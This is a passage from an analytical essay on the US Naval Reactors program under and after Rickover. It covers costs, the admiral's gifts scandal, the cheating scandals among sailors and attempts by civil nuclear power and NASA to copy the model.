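The program also kept innovating. It developed reactors cooled by natural circulation and cores that last as long as the ship, and the new *Columbia*-class missile submarines will use electric drive. Spending on technology for future submarines is due to rise from $67.5 million in 2026 to $317.6 million in 2031, according to the Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. A second reactor office might have produced a lighter plant at an acceptable risk, or another troubled reactor like *Seawolf*'s.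 Without such an office for comparison, the charge that the program held back innovation is plausible but unproven.

### Nuclear escorts and a smaller fleet

Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a former chief of naval operations, said that the Navy's enemies were the Soviet Union first and Rickover second. He objected that the money spent on nuclear surface ships could have bought a larger fleet. An aircraft carrier needs many escorts, and each nuclear-powered escort cost more than a similar conventional one.

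The Navy eventually had nine nuclear-powered cruisers, counting two first classed as a destroyer and a frigate. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Nuclear-Powered Trump Class Battleships Will Reverse One Of The Navy's "Largest Mistakes"* that the ships were expensive and complex to operate, and that the Navy retired all nine in the 1990s as military budgets fell. The Navy kept nuclear power in its submarines and carriers.

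A recent estimate shows how much the reactors in a surface ship can cost. The Navy plans to build 15 nuclear-powered battleships, which President Trump announced in December 2025. CBO's *The Navy's New Battleship Program* (2026), a study by Congress's budget office, puts the cost at $275 billion. Conventional versions would cost about $243 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *First Trump-class battleship could cost more than $23B* (2026), so nuclear power adds about 13%. The number of ships a budget can buy is

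budget ÷ [cost of a conventional ship × (1 + nuclear premium)]

If nuclear battleships cost 13% more than conventional ones, the money for 15 conventional battleships would buy 13 nuclear ones. The premium is probably higher for smaller ships like cruisers, because the reactor makes up a larger share of their cost. At a 50% premium, the money for 15 conventional ships would buy only 10 nuclear ones. These figures cover only construction. Nuclear ships save fuel, but CBO did not have enough information to estimate how much. They also need specially trained crews and are expensive to dispose of.

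The current chief of naval operations, Admiral Daryl Caudle, disagrees with Zumwalt. In May 2026 he told Congress that giving up nuclear surface ships was "one of the largest mistakes" the Navy ever made, and pointed to its trouble fueling conventional ships during operations against Iran. Fueling is a real weakness of conventional ships. But in January Caudle had said that nuclear power would delay the battleship too long, and in April the Navy secretary lost his job two days after calling a nuclear battleship unlikely. Reports gave several reasons for the dismissal, but the timing still makes Caudle's change of mind weaker evidence than the fuel problem itself.

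Zumwalt's argument has come up again in the debate over the proposed Trump-class battleship. *Trump-class battleship could cost almost as much as an aircraft carrier* (Roza, 2026) reports CBO's warning that concentrating firepower in a few large ships conflicts with the Navy's goal of spreading it among many. A House subcommittee wants the Navy to explain how it would build the battleships without disrupting its other nuclear ships (Exchange Monitor, 2026). *Did The Blue Wave Just Sink Trump's Battleship?* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that opposition in both parties was already growing before the November elections.

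Zumwalt was probably right about the cruisers, given how readily the Navy gave them up. The extra money bought range and the ability to sail without refueling from tankers, but not reactor safety, since conventional cruisers have no reactors.

### Shipyard claims and the admiral's gifts

In the 1970s private shipyards asked the Navy for large payments beyond their contract prices, arguing that the Navy's changes and delays had raised their costs. Rickover thought the claims were inflated. In *"60 Minutes" Interview by Diane Sawyer*, Sawyer said that Rickover "declared war" on General Dynamics, which owned the Electric Boat yard, and accused it of trying to cheat the government.

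Later events gave his suspicions some support. In March 1981 the head of the Naval Sea Systems Command called the workmanship at Electric Boat "shocking", according to the Congressional Research Service. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Freezes Contracts at General Dynamics* (1985) reported that Navy Secretary John Lehman accused the company of "maximizing profits without regard for the public trust". Lehman froze negotiations on contracts worth up to $1 billion until the company adopted a code of ethics and settled $75 million in disputed claims. This doesn't prove that any particular claim from the 1970s was false, since a yard can do bad work and also suffer from the Navy's changes.

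At the same news conference, Lehman announced that he had formally censured Rickover for accepting gifts from General Dynamics. A Navy board had found that Rickover accepted $67,628.33 worth between 1961 and 1977. Lehman called many of the gifts "clearly unethical and possibly illegal" and fined the company ten times their value.

The Navy later published a list totaling $68,703, according to Time's *Fresh Fish for Rickover*. It included $16,200 for 504 chauffeured trips, $1,871 for cleaning his suits, and diamond earrings and a jade pendant worth $1,125 together. Rickover had also asked for 30 to 50 pounds of fresh fish at each submarine launching. The jewelry could not pass for ordinary hospitality, though some of the rest could, such as the car trips at about $32 each.

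The company insisted that the gifts had no effect on how Rickover handled its contracts, and his attacks on it make that fairly believable. But Time's *Overrun Silent, Overrun Deep* reported that its executives regarded the favors as part of the cost of doing business and keeping him happy. Time's *Gifts for the Admiral* reported that Lehman also had a panel look into possible gifts from Newport News, General Electric and Westinghouse. Those companies built Rickover's ships and ran his laboratories.

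Rickover banned his representatives from socializing with contractors but exempted himself. He began accepting gifts from contractors in 1961, and the investigations came only after he had retired. His system had no reliable way to find the director's own lapses, though it was good at finding other people's.

### The cost today

Congress gave the program $2.13 billion through the Department of Energy for 2026, and the department asked for $2.39 billion for 2027. A House committee authorized $150 million less than the department requested, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026). The Navy pays separately for the ships and their crews. The Department of Energy would spend $72 million, or 3% of its 2027 request, on the federal employees who direct and supervise the work, including their training, travel and equipment.

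The largest item by far is $692 million for a new facility in Idaho to unload and package used fuel. The facility's budget is growing by more than the program's total budget this year, so spending on everything else would fall slightly. The program has revised its estimate for the facility four times since construction began.

| Date of estimate | Total cost | Completion (fiscal year) |
|---|---|---|
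| September 2018 | $1.69 billion | 2025 |
| October 2019 | $2.06 billion | 2026 |
| July 2021 | $2.33 billion | 2026 |
| October 2022 | $3.00 billion | 2028 |
| May 2025 | $4.53 billion | 2031 |

The contractor blamed a shortage of construction workers, the pandemic and unexpected geology for the first increases. The concrete foundation then cracked. According to GAO's *Naval Reactors* (2024), the concrete subcontractor had not followed its quality program, and work stopped for about four months in 2022. The contractor later reported that the subcontractor had not fully understood the foundation's quality requirements.

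The program's principles require stopping work over cracked concrete, and that part of the delay may have improved safety. Letting a subcontractor start without understanding the requirements only wasted money. GAO also found that the program had relied on its main contractor to explain the overruns, in assessments that the project's own managers signed, and had obtained no independent cost estimate or assessment since 2018. Rickover's rules called for an independent check on even a dedicated person's work. Houston told senators in April 2026 that the program had now commissioned independent reviews.

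Other nuclear construction projects have similar problems. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) counted $4.8 billion in overruns across 16 projects run by the rest of the National Nuclear Security Administration. But the Idaho facility alone is $2.8 billion over its first estimate, so the program's discipline with reactor components has evidently not extended to constructing buildings.

Hiring qualified people is harder than paying for buildings. The budget documents show the Department of Energy's part of the program averaged 230 federal employees in 2025, against an approved 246. Houston said it was "increasingly challenging" to attract qualified people because employers across the economy want them. He asked for money to improve retention among civilians, contractors and the military, but gave no figures for how many sailors leave or how long they work.

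Much of the strain on sailors comes from the program's safety methods. Crews stand watch, maintain the plant, run drills and study for frequent examinations, and a submarine has little room for extra people to share the work. Training probably makes crews safer up to a point. Beyond that point, tired operators make more mistakes, experienced ones resign, and the extra work starts to make the plant less safe. The Navy would need to compare hours, errors and resignations across ships to find that point.

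### Which costs bought safety?

It is easy to see how shielding, rejected castings and repeated examinations would prevent accidents, and plausible that long tenure and independence from superiors would help. The effect of fear is harder to judge. A shipyard manager who dreaded Rickover's visit had a reason to fix his problems first, but he would have had the same reason if Rickover had politely refused to accept bad work.

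The accident record cannot show whether Rickover's insults to candidates were necessary, because it has been as clean since he left as it was under him. Less serious failures, such as candidates failing their training, are common enough to compare between his tenure and later ones. If later directors treated candidates better and just as many passed, the insults were unnecessary.

The Navy could also have tested the interviews. If the people Rickover turned away would have failed academically at twice the 12% rate of those he admitted, the Navy would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference by admitting about 160 of them at random and comparing them with as many ordinary entrants. The risk would have been small, because everyone still had to pass the same examinations before supervising a reactor. Academic failure rates do not measure character, so the Navy would also have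 had to track how the officers performed at sea.

A rougher comparison is with Vice Admiral William Raborn, who ran the crash program that put nuclear missiles on submarines. The New York Review of Books judged him at least as brilliant a manager as Rickover. His success suggests that a demanding Navy project did not need a leader like Rickover. It is weaker evidence about whether decades of safety did, because the submarines ran on Rickover's reactors, which his office continued to look after.

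The best way to judge the program's spending is to compare it with another office's spending on the same job. The program estimated that demolishing the *Nautilus* prototype in Idaho would cost about $870 million after inflation. Another part of the Department of Energy did it for about $117 million, according to Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 37 No. 19*. The program might have spent less than its estimate, but the plant had shut down decades earlier, so the safety of a running reactor cannot explain a sevenfold difference.

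## Did the safety culture outlast Rickover?

Rickover never groomed a successor, so when the Navy made him retire in 1982, nobody knew how much of the program would survive without him. The structure, the training and the clean accident record have lasted for the 44 years since. The program has had more trouble with honesty. In three well-documented cases between 2007 and 2014, the Navy discovered that sailors had falsified reactor records or cheated on examinations, and one group had gone undetected for at least seven years.

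### How Rickover lost his job

By 1981 Rickover was 81 and depended on two-year waivers of the Navy's retirement age, which a president could decline to renew. That November the new Navy Secretary, John Lehman, who was 39 according to Time's *Newest Sub, Oldest Sailor*, recommended that he retire.

Lehman later wrote in his memoir that Rickover's achievements were in the past and that his grip on the Navy was harming it. The two men had also clashed over the Navy's 1981 settlement with General Dynamics, which Rickover thought far too generous to the shipbuilder. The Los Angeles Times (1986) described Rickover's forced retirement as showing how firmly Lehman controlled personnel.

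An incident at sea gave Lehman another argument. On July 27, 1981, Rickover took charge of a "crash back" test on the new submarine USS *La Jolla*, in which a submerged submarine moving ahead suddenly reverses its propeller. The submarine temporarily lost depth control, and later accounts blame Rickover's handling of the test. The error was in ship handling and did not involve the reactor, but it made his age harder to ignore.

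The last waiver ran out on January 31, 1982. *Lehman's Navy*, a Christian Science Monitor review of Lehman's memoir, recounts his version of a final meeting in which Rickover insulted him in front of a confused President Reagan.

### What the law preserves

The day after Rickover retired, Reagan issued Executive Order 12344 for the purpose of "preserving the basic structure, policies, and practices" of the program. The order gave Rickover's successors many of the powers he had won by maneuvering (Reagan Library, 1982). It does not explain each clause, so the purposes in this table are inferences.

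| Clause | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| One person directs the program in both the Navy and the Department of Energy | The two halves working against each other, or each leaving a problem to the other |
| The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion | A general manager who has to take the engineers' word for everything |
| The term is eight years, and the President must approve the appointment | A director who leaves before his decisions have had consequences, or one who never leaves |
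| The two secretaries must agree before they end or extend a term | One secretary removing a director for holding up a ship |
| A naval officer who takes the post is nominated for the rank of admiral | Senior officers using their rank to overrule him |
| The director has direct access to both secretaries | Officials in between softening or blocking a warning |
| He also has direct access to everyone who supervises, operates or maintains the plants | Captains or contractors controlling what he hears |
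| He is responsible for the plants from research and design to final disposal | Designers ignoring the cost of repairs and waste, or a problem falling between two offices |
| He sets and enforces the safety standards | Another office relaxing a standard to save time or money |
| His agreement is needed in choosing, training and assigning the people who run the plants | The Navy filling a vacancy with someone unqualified |

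The clause on ending a term gives later directors more legal protection than Rickover had. To remove Rickover, Lehman only had to persuade the President to let a waiver lapse. To dismiss a later director early, he would also have needed the Energy Secretary's agreement. But the order does not check the director's own judgment on safety.

Any later president could have revoked the order, so Congress passed a law in 1984 that keeps it in force until another law changes it. Under the 1999 law that created the National Nuclear Security Administration, the director reports to the Energy Secretary through the head of that agency. GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* shows that he still kept his direct access to the secretary. The agency head's general authority also doesn't cover the functions the order gives to Naval Reactors.

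In December 2025 Congress repealed the section that held the 1984 provision and restated the provision in the part of federal law that covers the armed forces, according to Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). The order did not change.

### What stayed the same

Rickover was a career engineer whose only command at sea was a minesweeper, for about three months in 1937. His successors, beginning with Admiral Kinnaird McKee, all came from inside the nuclear navy and had commanded submarines. They knew from experience how crews live with a reactor, though none had spent a career designing one.

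Two of Rickover's successors, Frank Bowman and Kirkland Donald, served the full eight years. John Richardson took over from Donald in November 2012, according to Military Times (2017), but left in 2015 to become chief of naval operations, the Navy's top officer. Rickover wanted people to treat a job as if they would hold it indefinitely, and a director who may be promoted out of the job has less reason to do so.

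The training sequence has barely changed. The first Nuclear Power School opened in Connecticut in January 1956 with six officers and 14 enlisted students, according to the U.S. Navy. The school has moved several times since, reaching the Charleston area in 1999. Students still go from the classroom to a working reactor and then to a ship, and the director still interviews officer candidates. Houston told senators in May 2025 that he had interviewed hundreds of them in his first year.

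The accident record is the best evidence that the program did not depend on Rickover personally. When Rickover died in 1986, Lehman credited the fleet with 3,000 ship-years of accident-free operation, so more than half of today's 7,700 reactor-years probably came after Rickover retired.

However, his successors inherited his designs, his procedures and many of the engineers he had trained. Large safety margins can also hide a decline in standards for a long time. A decline would probably show first in smaller things, such as whether sailors did the checks they signed for.

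### False chemistry records on the *Hampton*

The water that cools a reactor must be very pure because the wrong chemistry gradually damages the metal it touches, so crews sample it regularly. In 2007, near the end of the submarine USS *Hampton*'s seven-month Pacific deployment, examiners from its squadron discovered that sailors had skipped a required daily analysis for more than a month and invented the results. HeraldNet's *Sailors skipped nuclear sub safety checks* reported that the examination was routine. According to Fox News, the Navy dismissed the captain, Commander Michael Portland, who had not caught the problem himself.

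The full investigation, whose report was released in March 2008, traced false records of weekly chemical tests back to November 2006, according to Fox News. The Navy disciplined 11 people, including the chief engineer, who also lost his job. It found no damage to the reactor core.

The report also described dozens of other integrity violations. One officer alleged that he and others had falsified test scores or received exam answers in advance. Rear Admiral Joe Walsh, who commanded the Pacific submarine force, partly blamed the captain for setting "unachievable standards", being intolerant of failure and berating people in public. People had made much the same criticisms of Rickover. The case supports the worry that a leader who frightens his crew will hear less about their mistakes.

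A former submarine engineer officer wrote in a blog post, *USS Hampton Investigation Report Released* (2008), that investigators could find some of the reported faults on even the best-run submarines. For instance, the report criticized the ship for giving senior people requalification exams that they had helped to prepare or review, which he said was normally almost impossible to avoid. If he was right, some of the exams on other submarines were weak too.

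### Shared answers on the *Memphis*

In November 2010 the Navy learned that someone had found an answer key in the email of a junior officer on the submarine USS *Memphis*. According to Fox News, the investigation report obtained by the Associated Press described sailors who received answers by email, took tests without a proctor and openly asked officers for the key. It is unclear how long this had gone on.

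The Navy relieved the captain within two weeks, though nobody accused him of cheating. It punished 13 people, about a tenth of the crew, and only three of them returned to the submarine.

Some of the cheating was a response to a bad exam. Investigators found that the exam's questions did not match the answers graders expected. Once the exam improved, five of eight sailors stopped using the answer keys. Better exams may therefore prevent more cheating than lectures about integrity do.

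Three former officers told the Associated Press that the cheating on the *Memphis* was an extreme example of a common practice. One of them, Christopher Brownfield, said that his superiors on USS *Hartford* had urged him to accept an answer key for a nuclear qualification exam, and that cheating on it was "almost universal". In 2005, as an instructor at the Navy's submarine school, he heard similar stories from members of about a dozen other crews. Thomas Dougan, a spokesman for Naval Reactors, said that among 16,000 nuclear-trained people, only one or two cheating cases a year ended with someone losing a nuclear qualification.

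The director was less reassuring in private. Two months before the *Memphis* case broke, Donald emailed the chief of naval operations about a book in which Brownfield had described the cheating. "I wish I could tell you that we solved the problem," he wrote, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy exam-cheating may fall into 'grey area'*. The submarine force later investigated a complaint that cheating was pervasive and dismissed it as unsubstantiated. Brownfield said no naval investigator had ever contacted him.

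### The "Pencil Files" at Charleston

In the longest-running case, instructors at the Charleston training site were cheating. They were experienced enlisted sailors who had already qualified on a reactor twice, once as students and once at sea. They had to qualify again, which included a written exam, to serve as engineering watch supervisors on one of the training ships.

*34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014) reports that someone had copied the exams and answers from a Navy computer, most likely between 2004 and 2006. The "Pencil Files" held all 600 answers to five versions of the exam, and a "Pencil Number" indicated which version to expect. Sailors shared the files by personal email, disk and thumb drive.

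The program had made cheating easy. Burns (2014) reported in *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* that the five versions of the exam came up in a predictable order and that the questions had hardly changed since 2004, although the written rules required frequent changes.

The scheme ended in February 2014, when a sailor reported it. The next day, in a briefing transcribed by the Department of Defense (2014), Richardson said that the sailor understood the value of integrity, which the Navy constantly stressed. But the investigators found that news coverage of cheating at an Air Force missile base had prompted the sailor to come forward by making the sailor more afraid of getting caught. They also found that 32 people on the ship had known about the scheme, and seven of them said they had kept quiet for fear of repercussions.

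The Navy first estimated that 20 to 30 sailors had cheated, but after more than 950 interviews it implicated 78. Richardson expelled 34 from the program, and the Navy began discharging them. He suspended the punishment of two others and cleared 32. The remaining 10, whom he considered the ringleaders, were still under criminal investigation that August.

The training reactors were already shut down for maintenance when the report came in. Richardson kept them shut until he was satisfied with the corrections. He also ordered retests for the remaining watch staff and assigned extra supervision. The program later tightened its control of the exams. Richardson also promised more ethics training and less pressure on the site's roughly 300 instructors, many of whom had complained of stress.

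### Was cheating rare, or was detection?

In the Navy's view, these cases show that its system caught a few dishonest people and punished them. The punishments were severe, and the *Hampton*'s squadron found the false records through a routine examination, which is how the program is supposed to work.

But the Charleston scheme went undetected for at least seven years in a program that constantly examines itself. At Richardson's request, the Navy's inspector general had already been reviewing the program's training and exams for about four months when the sailor came forward.

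A low number of known cases could mean that few people cheat or that few get caught. Suppose the Navy finds an average of 1.5 groups of cheats a year, in line with Dougan's figure, and each group has the same chance of discovery every year. If the number of groups is steady, it equals 1.5 divided by that chance.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Chance that a group lasts seven years | Groups active at any time |
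|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 3 |
| 30% | 8% | 5 |
| 10% | 48% | 15 |
| 4% | 75% | about 38 |

The Charleston group's long survival makes the top row unlikely. It is little help in choosing among the other rows, because Charleston is the worst known case and other groups may have been easier to find. The published number of cases is consistent with both the third row and the bottom row. In the third row, 15 groups of five sailors would be less than 0.5% of the program's operators, which is roughly what the Navy believes. In the bottom row, more than half of the Navy's 70 or so submarines could have had a group in 2011, which is closer to Brownfield's account.

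Most of the sailors who cheated were probably still competent to run a reactor. Richardson pointed out that the instructors also had to pass a three-person oral board and a practical test on the plant, and that later inspections of their work had raised no major concerns. Even the former officers who called cheating common said that the reactors were safe.

Still, those inspections had not distinguished people who passed the written exam honestly from people who had the answers. Either the exam tested little that mattered on watch, or the other checks were too weak to reveal what the cheaters hadn't learned. Either way, the written scores were much weaker evidence of competence than the program had assumed.

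Both readings are partly right. The program punished dishonesty severely when it found it, but for years part of its system for measuring knowledge did not work. It also held sailors responsible more thoroughly than it held their supervisors. Leaving the questions almost unchanged for a decade was a management failure, yet the only published consequence for anyone in charge was a verbal warning to one officer. Richardson took "full responsibility" on the first day, although most of the cheating had happened before he became director. The next year he got the Navy's top job.

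None of this proves that standards fell after Rickover left. The embossed signatures at the prototypes in 1979 suggest that his staff worried about cheating too. Nobody has published comparable figures from his time.

### Pressure on people and equipment

The stress that Charleston's instructors described could get worse if the program lacks people or working reactors to train them on. In April 2014, two months after the scandal broke, Richardson said in testimony published by the Senate Armed Services Committee (2014) that the program had received over $450 million less than it needed during the previous five years. He expected to have to shut down one of its two New York prototype reactors for lack of maintenance money, which would leave 450 sailors untrained.

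More recently, the program's directors have worried about keeping experienced staff. Houston testified in 2025 that ships which can serve for more than half a century require "staffing continuity and longevity", and that the program was working with its laboratories and the private shipyards to compete for people. A year later, he called recruitment increasingly challenging. Many of the program's methods, such as letting an engineer's signature stand for a whole decision, depend on engineers with long experience.

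Much of the equipment is old as well. Houston told senators that many of the program's facilities had been in use since Rickover's time, and that the building where engineers examine used reactor cores was over 60 years old. Without those examinations, he said, the Navy might have to restrict how it operates its ships when problems arise. The program also faces about $6 billion in cleanup costs for old sites.

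Houston reassured the senators that captains returning from deployment consistently told him their plants were running very well. Such reports are useful, but the captain of the *Hampton* could not have warned a director about the missing water samples, because he had not discovered the problem through his own oversight.

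## Has the model worked when others copied it?

People have copied Rickover's program in civil nuclear power, spaceflight, weapons production, foreign navies and hospitals, with results ranging from good to harmful. Outsiders usually get a description of the program and perhaps a few retired officers, while Rickover's successors inherited his engineers, his ships and an executive order that protected their powers. Copying seems to have worked best where the borrowers ran a settled technology and could quickly tell when something had gone wrong, but there are too few cases to prove that those conditions made the difference.

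### Are accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow started the modern argument with his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open, but a control panel light led the operators to think it had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The 2019 essay *High reliability organizations* quotes Perrow's verdict that "the system caused the accident, not the operators".

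Perrow blamed the plant's interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. He thought any system with both would eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff. Extra safety devices might not help, because each one adds more interactions. He also saw a dilemma for managers, because tight coupling calls for strict central control but complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise.

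In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that seemed to prove him wrong. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described the flight decks of American aircraft carriers. Almost the whole crew of a carrier changes every 40 months, and many of the sailors are about 20 years old, yet they land jets on a short, moving runway with few serious accidents. The lowest-ranking sailor on deck can stop flight operations without asking anyone, and his superiors will not punish him if he is wrong. The Berkeley group came to call such places high-reliability organizations. These organizations trained constantly, learned from near misses, kept backup people and equipment, and had leaders who put safety first.

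Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. No American weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to support the Berkeley theory. But in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly secret archives to uncover a series of close calls. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

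The theories lead to different predictions about an organization that copies Naval Reactors. The Berkeley researchers would expect the right habits to make it safer. Perrow would expect fewer simple failures but still the occasional catastrophe. Sagan would expect managers to protect their own budgets and reputations, and so to learn too little from near misses. In a summary of his work, *Limits of safety*, he predicted that new nuclear states would run even greater risks of a weapons accident than the United States had.

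These forecasts are hard to test against each other because they all allow for some improvement and catastrophes are rare. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues complain in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that a plane crash can be counted as support for Perrow and a falling crash rate as support for the Berkeley researchers.

Their other criticism, which is more useful to anyone copying the model, is that the Berkeley group chose organizations with good records, so it could not show that the habits it observed had caused those records. The people in these organizations also understood the technical side of their work almost completely, and their processes changed slowly. An organization working with a new technology might copy every habit and gain much less. Leveson and colleagues add that a junior sailor can safely be allowed to wave off a landing because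 waving off is nearly always the safe choice. Shutting down a reactor is usually safe too, but the shutdown on *Thresher* may have helped to sink the submarine.

The Berkeley theory also probably does not describe Rickover's program. Soule, who has experience of naval nuclear maintenance, points out in *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe* that the researchers watched the carriers' flight decks and not their propulsion plants. Rochlin and colleagues found that much of the flight deck's know-how was unwritten and learned on the job. Reactor operators, by contrast, work from detailed written procedures. Naval Reactors (2003) told a federal safety board that its practices included centralized technical control of all aspects of the work. The Berkeley researchers instead stressed decentralized decisions.

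The reactor program's good habits may not spread even to the rest of the same ship. In February 2001 the nuclear submarine USS *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese training vessel and killed nine people. According to APSF (2003), a newsletter on anesthesia safety, the sonar operator and another technician did not question their captain's actions, although their jobs required them to. The Navy had selected and trained the submarine's officers by Rickover's methods, and the reactor did not cause the accident.

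### Shippingport and Three Mile Island

The closest civilian copy of the naval program was the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania. Rickover's office directed its design and construction, Westinghouse's Bettis laboratory developed the reactor, and Duquesne Light, a local utility, ran the plant. Naval Reactors kept a representative in the control room who could order a shutdown. The station ran from 1957 to 1982 without a reactor accident, and its last core produced slightly more nuclear fuel than it consumed. Its electricity cost several times as much as a coal plant's, which the government accepted because it wanted a demonstration.

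Shippingport shows that the method could work on land when Rickover's own office applied it. But 25 years of running one reactor is weak evidence about accident rates, and no ordinary utility could have afforded the plant.

The rest of the industry adopted the pressurized-water reactor but left out most of the supervision. Dozens of utilities bought plants from several manufacturers, and no single engineering office was responsible for them all. The plants also grew quickly in output. Shippingport produced about 60 megawatts of electricity, and the Three Mile Island reactor that melted, which started up 21 years later, produced about 900.

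The industry did hire many of the Navy's people. All four operators in the control room when the accident began had served in the nuclear Navy. Their training had taught them not to let the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure of the coolant, fill up with water, and they cut back the emergency cooling largely for that reason. A submarine's reactor is small and gives off much less heat after shutdown, so a crew that made the same mistake there would have had more time to recover. The utility did not have the engineers of Rickover's program to work out what its operators needed to relearn.

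Two months after the accident, a House subcommittee asked Rickover to explain how his program worked. He told its members that people always expected him to have a "simple, easy gimmick", but he had none. He believed that no part of his program worked without the others. If he was right, copying one or two parts should achieve little. The industry next copied only some of the parts, which made a good test of his claim.

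### The industry's own inspectors

In December 1979 nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. A presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident had called for something like it. INPO's first president, Dennis Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had been the first captain of *Nautilus*, and many of INPO's early staff also came from the nuclear Navy.

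INPO borrowed the Navy's inspections and its high standards for training. About every two years, a team of inspectors and engineers from other utilities spends a couple of weeks at a plant, watches people work and grades the plant. The grades are secret, but chief executives hear one another's at a private meeting, and the plants' insurer considers them when setting premiums. INPO also accredits training programs. It cannot choose a plant's operators, approve its design or order it to shut down, so it lacks most of the powers of a director of Naval Reactors.

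The industry's performance improved. In 1980, American reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic emergency shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation, a little under a year of running time. By the late 1990s they averaged fewer than one. The plants produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000.

INPO probably deserves a fair amount of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The civil regulator, the NRC, also tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and in the 1990s larger companies began buying plants from weaker owners. Reactors in other countries became more reliable too.

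No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979, but that is weaker evidence of reduced risk than it sounds. Only about a tenth of the industry's reactor-years came before that accident, so if the risk had never changed and there was going to be one such accident, it had about a 10% chance of coming that early. Dividing the record at the accident also guarantees that the earlier period looks worse.

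INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC discovered that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant shut down. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the utility's board, and the company's top executives left. The letter worked partly because the regulator had already closed the plant, so INPO's private pressure is not good evidence that an industry can manage without a regulator.

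A plant can also run reliably and still be in danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking coolant had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the pressure. The owner had put off a thorough inspection while the plant kept producing power. Scram counts would not have revealed the problem, which supports the warning by Leveson and colleagues against equating reliability with safety.

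Still, INPO is the best evidence against Rickover's claim that the parts of his program work only together. Utilities copied the inspections and training without the central control, and they seem to have benefited a lot.

### Milton Shaw and the civil reactor program

Milton Shaw copied almost the opposite parts of Rickover's model. He joined Naval Reactors in 1950, worked on *Nautilus* and the carrier *Enterprise*, and left in 1961. From 1964 to 1973 he ran reactor development for the Atomic Energy Commission. People in the field saw him as Rickover's protégé, and he ran the program in the naval style. He moved decisions from the national laboratories to his headquarters, demanded strict quality assurance and concentrated the money on a few designs.

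Shaw's main project was a sodium-cooled breeder reactor. The Oak Ridge laboratory had a rival design that dissolved its fuel in molten salt, and a small experimental version had run well in the late 1960s. Shaw ended work on the molten-salt design, arguing that the sodium design was more mature. The sodium program led to the Clinch River project in Tennessee. Congress spent more than $1 billion on that project and canceled it in 1983, before the reactor was finished.

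The effect on safety research was more serious. Utilities were ordering water-cooled plants that depended on emergency cooling if a large pipe broke. In small tests in Idaho around 1970, most of the emergency water escaped before it reached the model core. Laboratory researchers wanted more money to study the problem, and some later complained that Shaw's office had diverted funds to the breeder and discouraged them from speaking openly. A larger Idaho test reactor, first planned in 1963, did not run its first nuclear test until December 1978, less than four months before the Three Mile Island accident. Shaw's insistence on naval quality assurance standards was one cause of the delay.

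Some of the criticism comes from supporters of molten-salt reactors, who have an obvious grievance. Their design had serious problems with corrosion and radioactive tritium, and it might have failed too. Shaw's superiors and the congressional committee in charge of atomic energy also wanted a breeder. The complaints about safety research are harder to dismiss. In 1973 the Commission's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and he resigned in protest.

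Rickover's approach suited engineers who had chosen a reactor and needed to make it dependable. Shaw applied it to research meant to find out which reactors to build and how they might fail. Strict documentation takes a lot of work for an experiment that engineers may redesign a month later. Central control also does more harm in research, because the director can close the laboratory that might have proved him wrong.

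Shaw also had weaker opposition than Rickover did. A comparison of the American and Soviet submarine programs (Oxford University Press, 2014) attributes the American program's greater caution partly to how power was spread. An American admiral had to deal with the rest of the Navy, the shipyards and Congress, and captains reported quickly if a plant did not work. Someone who copies Rickover's authority without those pressures may get quite different results.

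### NASA before and after *Columbia*

NASA began studying the submarine force before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. In July 2002 NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, a former Navy secretary, wrote to the Navy secretary at the time about the similarities between submarines and human spaceflight, according to SpaceNews. A joint team began work that August. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), which covered SUBSAFE, came out on December 20. *Columbia* took off 27 days later with seven people aboard and broke up on February 1, 2003, because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. The team stopped work until mid-April and then turned to Naval Reactors.

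Nobody could have reformed NASA in 27 days, so the accident doesn't show that the exchange failed. NASA had also tried to fix its safety organization before. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes what happened after the *Challenger* accident in 1986:

- A presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but left its safety staff dependent on other programs for money.
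- In 1990 Congress's auditors reported that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organization.
- In 1996 NASA handed much of the shuttle work to a single contractor and gave up tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections.
- In 1999 a review team warned that NASA was using past success to justify accepting more risk.

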